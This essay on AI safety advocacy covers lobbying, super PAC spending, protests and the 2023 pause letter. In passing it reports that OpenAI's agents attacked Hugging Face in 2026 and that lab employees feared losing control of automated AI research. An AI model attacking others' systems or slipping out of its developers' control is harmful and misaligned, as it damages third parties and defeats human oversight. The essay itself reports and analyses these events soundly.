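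In a March 2026 essay, Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, applied the charge to the same dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes the essay at length. According to Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here*, Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon came to find these limits intolerable, and talks collapsed over the analysis of commercially purchased data about Americans. Mock thinks advocates had spent years telling officials that whoever controls AI controls the future, and he compares Hegseth to a child who wants a toy after watching adverts for it.

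That vivid comparison has little evidence behind it. The Pentagon already had Claude, and the quarrel was over who could set the terms of its use. Mock also says the advocates apparently never considered what this kind of government would do with AI, but Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* reports that safety researchers had long worried about governments using AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing.

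There is somewhat better evidence that writing about AGI has encouraged people to think in terms of a race. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* discusses an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which imagines AGI giving its owner a decisive military advantage, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which defence officials worry about a rival's six-month lead. The article says such fears are widely shared among defence intellectuals, but that doesn't show that these two texts caused them.

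Landau-Taylor had predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. The Trump administration became convinced in 2026, which Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes to a new frontier model, not to lobbying. The government put the National Security Agency in charge of testing for cyberattack, which fits his prediction reasonably well. But contrary to his prediction, it also discussed licensing and forced Fable 5 off the market for a time.

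Unlike Elmore, Landau-Taylor thinks delay could easily make things worse. He argues that American institutions are in decline, so the government may handle AI less competently in 2035 than in 2025. A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the EA Forum replied that dangerous AI would probably do limited damage before it did anything catastrophic, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from this. If Landau-Taylor is right that warnings about AI also advertise it, a mass movement would advertise it more than anything advocates have done so far.

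### The case for a broader base

Fear of that outcome was one reason the early safety community avoided publicity. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer, grants that the fear was reasonable, because Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But it argues that silence no longer protects anyone, because industry lobbyists and populist politicians are already telling the public what to think about AI, without opposition from safety advocates.

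In a 2025 Seismic poll that the essay cites, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. People worry far more about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks advocates should start from these concerns, which he calls symptoms of a deeper problem, that a few billionaires have enormous power and no guardrails. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the law will suit whichever groups have organized. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants to use such concerns as "side roads" to the subject of extinction.

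PauseAI takes a different approach. Felix de Simone, its American organising director, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their worry about AI. PauseAI US has also moved away from protests outside company offices. Elmore moved to Washington in 2026, and her group now focuses on getting constituents to talk to their representatives. Outside these groups, Garrison Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026) looks for lessons in the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons.

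### Leicht's objections and the protests of 2026

Leicht thinks a popular movement would damage the two advantages advocates already have, the public's unprompted sympathy and the respect given to their experts. The sympathy is useful, he argues, because it looks genuine. A politician cares about 5,000 protesters only as a sign of what millions of others think. Ninety-nine senators voted down the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws after figures on the populist right, such as Steve Bannon, convinced them that ordinary conservatives hated it. If safety donors had been paying for a movement on the right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the anger as astroturf, a paid imitation of a popular campaign.

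Leicht also expects a movement to escape its founders' control, because safety policy has to change as the technology does and crowds don't easily change their demands. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. In 2025 he gave a threshold of 10²⁵ operations as an example of a demand that was already unworkable, and a year later Casar's bill to pause AI contained the same number.

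His worry about allies also looks justified. On 20 October 2026 an organisation called Irreplaceable held a national walkout to "freeze" AI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions founded it in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE as partners, alongside the safety campaigners of Stop the AI Race. This is the broad base that McCoy wants, and it leans heavily to the left. De Simone had said that advocates must at all costs avoid a partisan divide like the one over climate change.

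So far the crowds have been small. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. A joint march there in February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, and another that November drew hundreds. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in March. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put its July march at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower figure. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported only dozens in September, when alarm about AI was near its height. The October walkout reached 50 cities and campuses, but about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office.

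These numbers weaken the claim that moderation wasted public energy between 2023 and 2025. If so few people marched in 2026, after much more alarming events, an earlier call would probably have brought out fewer. Elmore herself has said that people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting. Polls show wide public support for slowing down, but the small crowds suggest that this support is hard to turn into a movement.

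Leicht also feared that the worst behaviour of any activist would discredit the experts. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' home addresses. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

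Posting in a group's open forum doesn't make someone its agent, and PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal. But a group that invites everyone can't choose who takes part. The Center for AI Safety had a related problem with Sherman, whom it hired to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

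Transformer's essay draws the opposite lesson from the attack, that angry people need organised politics as an outlet. It notes that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. Confrontation can also help moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and annoyed the public, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with making home insulation a prominent issue, which then helped milder groups. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can tell the moderates from the radicals, but doubts it could in AI safety, where the two might share donors. He would rather fund separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, which represents young people.

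One firebombing is not enough evidence to tell whether a movement restrains violence or encourages it. There was also little sign afterward of damage to the experts' standing, and Trump officials began to take AI safety seriously that same month.

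## The view that opponents and events, not advocates, caused the losses

Defenders of the advocates can reply to both groups of critics that better choices by the advocates would hardly have changed the result. In this view, AI companies and their investors had so much money at stake that they would have fought any binding rule, however mild and whoever proposed it. Concern about AI in 2023 also came largely from the shock of ChatGPT. It would have faded anyway as governments saw how much money AI might bring and worried about falling behind China, and as a new administration took office in the United States.

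Much of the evidence comes from Kraus, who wrote to explain the retreat, not to defend anyone. He isn't wholly detached, though, because he used to work at CAIP.

### The election, China and the economy

The effect of Trump's return is the easiest to document. Much of the international work on AI safety had depended on the Biden administration. A former White House adviser says the G7 based its code of conduct largely on promises AI companies had made to Biden. Trump's administration lobbied against the EU's AI Act and threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American companies. Kraus suspects that foreign leaders who wanted good relations with Trump became reluctant to push AI policies he disliked. AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election, so it would be hard to blame AI safety advocates for the result.

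Rivalry with China had influenced American technology policy for years and intensified from late 2024. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, an October 2024 speech by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, cast the government as an enabler of the leading AI companies. A congressional commission then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach superhuman AI first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause record losses in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares. Since Sullivan's speech and the commission's report both came under Biden, a Democratic successor would probably have felt the same pressure.

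The best evidence for the economic cause is France's reversal. In 2022 France proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models, but 18 months later, a year before Trump's election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the Act could "kill Mistral". Kraus also cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, but the American increase was only four points, too small to explain much.

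Trump's 2024 victory and DeepSeek's release of R1 explain the change of tone in 2025 better than they explain some of the advocates' defeats. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before either event, so defenders of the advocates have to explain that veto mainly by the companies' opposition.

### What each side spent on lobbying

From 2020 to 2022, about 1,300 people a year lobbied the US government on AI, or roughly one federal lobbyist in ten. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for the watchdog Public Citizen, found that the number then rose every year, reaching more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in 2025. The report counted anyone whose disclosure forms mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. Companies and trade groups did 82% of the hiring in 2025, while unions, universities and advocacy groups did the rest.

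Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned nearly $300 million from 2023 to 2025, compared with about $120 million in the previous four years. These totals include some work on other subjects, because the firms don't have to itemise their fees, and they exclude what companies spend on their own lobbying staff.

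Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* show that Meta spends far more on lobbying than the companies that only develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun lobbying in 2023, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). In 2025 each spent around $3 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz come from Alamalhodaei's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (2025). The dollar amounts below cover lobbying on every subject.

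| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lobbying on AI | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Meta | $19.3M | $24.2M | $26.3M |
| Amazon | $17.8M | $17.6M | $17.9M |
| Microsoft | $9M | $9.5M | $9.4M |
| OpenAI | $0.26M | $1.76M | just under $3M |
| Anthropic | $0.28M | $0.72M | $3.1M |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95M | $1.8M | $1.49M by August |

Amazon's and Microsoft's lobbying budgets hardly changed while the number of AI lobbyists rose by more than half. The two companies' lobbyists had probably just added AI to the subjects they already covered.

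The advocates had much less money. An OpenSecrets analysis, which Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found that groups concerned with AI governance typically spent in the low six figures or less. Its examples are mostly civil rights organisations, so it gives only a rough idea of what AI safety groups spent. Anthropic's lobbying helps the advocates on some bills, but the company also has its own commercial interests.

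ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because Congress had not regulated AI. That is weak evidence that the campaign worked, since lobbyists like to take credit and Congress often fails to legislate for other reasons. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general data privacy law, though that debate did not involve predictions of extinction.

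### Andreessen Horowitz enters politics

The most determined opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies. In December 2023 its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He warned that misguided regulation could kill an industry, as he thought it had killed nuclear power. The firm would judge candidates on technology alone. "If they want to choke off important technologies, we are against them," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno Optimism*.

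By July 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had given nearly $50 million to political committees. Karpf (2024) points out in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), published that month, the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They then endorsed Trump. AI was therefore only one of their reasons for entering politics, and they might have done so even if AI safety advocates had been gentler.

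Andreessen Horowitz's influence grew after the 2024 election. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the firm, notes that Marc Andreessen claimed in December 2024 to be spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, helping Trump with appointments and policy. By early 2026, senior officials considering a move on AI regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

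### Leading the Future and the Bores race

In August 2025, a month after the Senate struck out a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network favours light national rules that override state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the network's strategy to Fairshake, which built up a large fund, punished a few candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties.

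Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against its main target, Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that this attack then drew in the groups linked to Anthropic. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts total pro-safety spending at $19 million. In June 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic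 primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

The attack probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future made him famous, though Calvin's group supports AI regulation, so he had reason to say this. The industry spent $8 million, but the seat went to Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores.

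Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

By November, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) reports a lower combined figure of $79 million, from a tracker that counts only House and Senate races. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of them in safe seats. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her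 "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

In the 2026 elections, the safety side had at least as much money as its opponents, though much of it came from another part of the AI industry. Leading the Future could not have caused the veto of SB 1047 or the other losses that came before its launch.

### Separating the causes

If companies organised before anyone proposed strict rules, strict rules can't have provoked them to organise. If they attacked mild proposals as fiercely as harsh ones, advocates would have gained little by asking for less. The best evidence would come from places where conditions were similar but advocates behaved differently. If advocates suffered a similar defeat there, their conduct probably wasn't decisive. Such comparisons are difficult because countries and states differ in many other ways.

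The timing of AI lobbying mostly supports the advocates. Lobbying surged in 2023, the year of the pause letter, but that was also the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and annual totals can't separate the two effects. Data on who hired lobbyists is more informative. Truthout reports that the number of health care clients lobbying on AI grew by 64% from 2023 to 2024, and the number in finance, insurance and property by 96%. Hospitals and banks hired lobbyists because AI was becoming important to their business. The pause letter is unlikely to have been the reason, and most of this growth would have happened without it.

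Many of the 3,570 lobbyists wanted contracts or subsidies, and some wanted stricter rules, so the figure is not a count of opponents of AI safety. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, while its chairman was pressing the government to protect copyright from AI companies.

Andreessen Horowitz's timing is harder to interpret. Horowitz made his announcement before the campaign over SB 1047, so that bill didn't bring the firm into politics. But the announcement came after a year of calls for pauses and licences, and within days of the EU's agreement on the AI Act, so the advocates' demands may well have added to his alarm. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for AI laws. That is plausible, but any campaign that helps pass laws an industry dislikes risks the same response, so the industry's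 reaction doesn't show that the advocates made a mistake.

Opponents did attack mild proposals. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. The failed moratorium would have blocked mild and strict state laws alike. Pre-emption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). But Leading the Future was more selective. It concentrated on Bores, who had led the campaign for New York's law, and backed Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants federal guardrails. It seems to have objected more to people who wrote state laws than to people who favoured some regulation. These cases also come from 2025 and 2026, after the fight over SB 1047 had hardened positions, so they don't show how companies would have treated a mild bill in early 2023.

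The cryptocurrency industry also fought regulation, and AI safety advocates had no part in that dispute. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, about three times as much as the AI industry's Leading the Future. Rich industries evidently fight regulation even when no one warns that their products could cause human extinction. The comparison is rough, because federal regulators had already sued many crypto companies, while AI companies in 2023 mostly faced proposals.

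### Opposition that advocates could have expected

Even if outside forces defeated the advocates, the advocates may still have made errors, because strategists have to plan for predictable opposition and some of this opposition was predictable. A new president could revoke Biden's order, and the 2024 election was likely to be close. Horowitz had publicly announced his plans, and Fairshake had spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter before the final fight over SB 1047. However, advocates could not have known when a Chinese company would release a model like R1.

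Whether the advocates should then have asked for less depends on which proposals the opposition would hurt most. In the chemical leaks example, the strict bill would prevent 100 leaks a year and had a 70% chance of passing, so the charity could expect it to prevent 70. The mild bill would prevent 40 and had a 90% chance, for an expected 36. If the chemical industry's money halves both chances, the expected figures fall to 35 and 18, and the strict bill is still better. But if the money cuts the strict bill's chance to 20% and the mild bill's only to 80%, the figures are 20 and 32, and the charity should switch. The size of the industry's budget therefore isn't enough to show whether the advocates should have asked for less. The attacks on mild bills are better evidence for the defence, because they suggest that switching would have helped less.

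The advocates could also have built political strength sooner. Public First appeared three years after ChatGPT, and only after its opponents had organised. CAIP was short of money in 2025 even though FLI had held hundreds of millions of dollars. Donors could have paid for more lobbying in 2023, though Anthropic was then much smaller and had less to give.

Even with more money, safety advocates would have had a harder task than their opponents. A federal law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, while opponents need to stop it only once. In 2026 the safety side matched the industry's election spending and had public support, but it still had no federal law by the end of November. Starting late was a weakness, but an earlier start would probably not have been enough to get a law through Congress by 2025.

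## The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

FLI's March 2023 letter is still the advocates' best-known demand, and critics blame it for many of the advocates' later troubles. The letter's request was narrower than some people remember. They recall it as a call to halt all AI research, or confuse it with a magazine article about airstrikes that appeared the same week.

### What FLI asked for

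The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but it didn't specify which governments or under what law.

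During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Any system that followed them should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to help governments set up new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, certify AI systems, decide who was liable for harm and fund safety research. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

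According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. Anyone could then add a name through FLI's website. Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and people maliciously added other people's names. FLI said it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not say the same about the rest. The total of 31,810 signatures is therefore only a rough measure of support.

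### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought FLI asked for too little. In Time on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He proposed that countries track every graphics processor sold, since these chips train AI models, and set a limit on computing power that would fall over the years.

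The passage on enforcement caused the most trouble. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to threaten stubborn countries with nuclear weapons, which he had not written. He explained in a note two days later that he meant conventional strikes, which carried a risk of nuclear retaliation by the target. He was describing action by governments and said explicitly that he did not mean private violence. Vice's headline was fairer than its article, because he had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing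 a full nuclear exchange.

Readers debated the article on the EA Forum, under the heading *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One objected that Yudkowsky's proposal went beyond enforcing a treaty, because he would bomb countries that had never signed it. Another sent the article to four friends outside the movement. One friend concluded that the world should slow AI drastically, and another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. A third commenter had expected the article to alienate people, but soon thought it might bring much more money into alignment research. These comments are too little evidence to say whether the article did harm. They are not evidence against FLI, which had not proposed airstrikes, although Yudkowsky had presented his article as a response to FLI's letter and casual readers could easily confuse the two.

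### The charges against the letter

No lab paused, so critics who called the demand infeasible were right. FLI believed that the companies privately wanted to stop and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure to compete. But each company would have needed a way to check that the others had stopped. Even in July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

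Max Tegmark has said that he had not expected the companies to stop. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Jaan Tallinn likewise wrote that he had supported the letter to publicise experts' fears and see how people responded. Both explanations are convenient given that the demand failed, but the institute had written in the letter's first week that the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for slower reforms. Starting a debate was therefore part of the plan from early on, and the letter could do that even if every lab ignored it.

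The critics have a stronger case about the length of the pause. FLI conceded that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also reassured people worried about foreign rivals that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Together, these answers mean that the pause was too short for most of the work meant to justify it. Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little, made much the same complaint, as he believed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

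The letter expressly ruled out "a pause on AI development in general", so it is less accurate to say that FLI set safety against progress. Still, its title began with the word "Pause", and many people probably read no further. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, argued in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the authors had lost credibility with developers. "It hurts the cause," he said. His own company stood to lose from restrictions on training, and there is little sign of lasting damage, since the heads of three leading labs signed the statement on extinction two months after the letter.

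Other critics think the letter used up a warning that advocates could give only once. Leicht's point about first impressions supports this, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's article already feared a "boy who cried wolf" effect if AI kept advancing and nothing terrible happened for a few years. But FLI gave no date for a disaster, so the letter could not be proved wrong by a deadline passing. The public didn't stop listening either. In Pew Research Center surveys, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both August 2023 and 2025. If the letter made anyone less receptive, it was more likely the politicians and aides Leicht describes.

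Elon Musk's signature made it easy for critics to call the letter insincere. The usual account is that he signed it and then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, but he had already registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter appeared. A rival who wanted time to catch up would have had good reason to ask the leaders to stop. Musk's conduct is little evidence about the motives of Bengio or Russell, who had no such company. FLI may not have known about xAI, but it knew that Musk had helped found OpenAI, and it could have foreseen that a famous businessman with interests in AI would dominate the coverage. His name also brought the letter much of its attention, so leaving him out would have meant less of it.

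### Belrose's case against pausing

Hoffman and others objected to the letter's politics. In the EA Forum's September 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous even if governments could impose one.

Belrose expected a pause to do harm in three ways. Alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Chips and methods would keep improving, so capabilities could jump when the pause ended. Some of the research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

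The first of these depends on researchers needing capable models to develop alignment techniques, so that stopping work on the models would hold back safety work too. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. She also cited newer techniques in which models criticise answers, sometimes using a written set of principles.

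Her second argument is much stronger against a long pause, such as Yudkowsky's indefinite halt if it ever ended, than against the six months in FLI's letter. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs quadruples every year, even during a pause. Labs could then restart with 4^0.5 = 2 times as much after six months, or 4⁵ = 1,024 times as much after five years. A doubling is smaller than many of the jumps labs have made without a pause.

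Other participants defended a later pause. David Manheim agreed that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate one, and wanted international rules that would let governments stop dangerous models later. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate described a "surgical" pause, which would begin only when models were advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet too dangerous. This timing allows for Belrose's point that safety researchers need good models.

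Belrose's optimism about alignment has held up less well. The techniques she praised made chatbots more useful and polite but did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What followed the letter

Six months after the letter, Axios judged that its organisers had lost the fight for a pause but might be winning a longer fight to slow AI down. Voters told pollsters they were worried. The White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies, Congress had held hearings, and Britain was about to host a summit on frontier AI. FLI claimed, understandably, that its letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

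Some of this was already under way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted in its report on the letter that the EU was negotiating sweeping AI rules. Britain published a plan the same day that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". Its approach changed markedly over the next seven months, and the letter may have contributed. But Leicht credits private briefings given to Sunak, and the statement on extinction also appeared during those months.

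The polls don't isolate the letter's effect either. Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. Those eight months included the letter, but also the release of GPT-4 and the first months of mass ChatGPT use. The polls that FLI cited in September 2023 were all taken after the letter, so they can't show a change from before it.

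The shock of ChatGPT may have caused both the letter and the political response. Separating its effect from the letter's would require weekly polls from around 29 March, or a comparable country where the letter got no coverage. The letter probably made it more respectable to voice extreme fears about AI, as Axios thought, but nobody has measured by how much.

The attention the letter drew did not quickly lead to new laws. Marcus, who had signed it, complained in September 2023 of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed none.

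### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The employees warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control what they built. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow this process if necessary.

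In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models immediately, without stopping training.

| | FLI's letter, March 2023 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Outside researchers, technology executives and the public | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | The head of Anthropic |
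| Wording | "Pause" | "Pace" | "Pace" |
| Request | Stop training models above GPT-4 for at least six months | Develop the tools to slow AI if needed | Admit outside evaluators, then coordinate among democracies, then worldwide |
| Slow down now? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Response of the companies | None paused | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too |

FLI's signatories in 2023 included a few DeepMind researchers, according to The Decoder. In 2026 they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but still only a small share of the labs' staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening that put the share at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, based on LinkedIn's estimates of staff numbers. xAI's staff were notably absent.

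Mowshowitz thinks the wording made the difference. People could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, and without using the word "pause". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless presented a request for preparations as a demand for action, so FLI would probably have had the same trouble with a milder letter in 2023.

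Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He agreed with Amodei's essay in September, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

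### Whether the first letter came too early

Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so an extra year or two would be valuable.

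He is hardly a neutral judge, since Anthropic was one of the labs that FLI wanted to stop. But Belrose had made a similar argument in 2023, without the benefit of hindsight, and that argument is a good reason to think a halt would have been worth less then than in 2026.

The objection that FLI acted too early is much weaker against the rest of its letter. Regulators can learn to track computing power, and auditors can learn to inspect a company, before any model is dangerous. The employees found such tools missing three years later, and outside evaluators are the first step in Amodei's own plan. Aguirre had complained in September 2023 that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". FLI was early in asking the labs to stop, but work on those tools should, if anything, have begun sooner.

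There is little evidence that the letter helped bring about the events of 2026. Amodei mentions it only to disagree with it, and attributes his change of mind to the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and to the attack on Hugging Face. The employees also wrote about automated research, and most of them would presumably have been just as worried if FLI had never published anything. In November, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

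FLI had a realistic alternative in 2023. OpenAI had recently said that it might at some point be important to have independent reviews before training and to limit the growth of computing power. FLI's letter quoted this and replied, "That point is now." FLI could instead have asked governments to prepare for that point, much as the employees did later, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to refuse. Such a letter might have won the companies' support and directed more of the attention of 2023 towards building the tools. But it would also have caused a much smaller stir, so there might have been less attention to direct.

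## Licensing, compute thresholds and limits on open-weight models

FLI asked the labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but a law needs a threshold that developers can measure before the system exists. So from 2023 on, advocates and officials drafted rules that would apply above a set amount of training compute. Some proposals set the threshold so low that they would have covered models people were already running on their own machines. Developers of open-weight models accused the safety movement of trying to ban their work, and many advocates answered that almost nobody wanted a ban. The developers were closer to the truth, though not about every proposal.

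### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually estimate training compute as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

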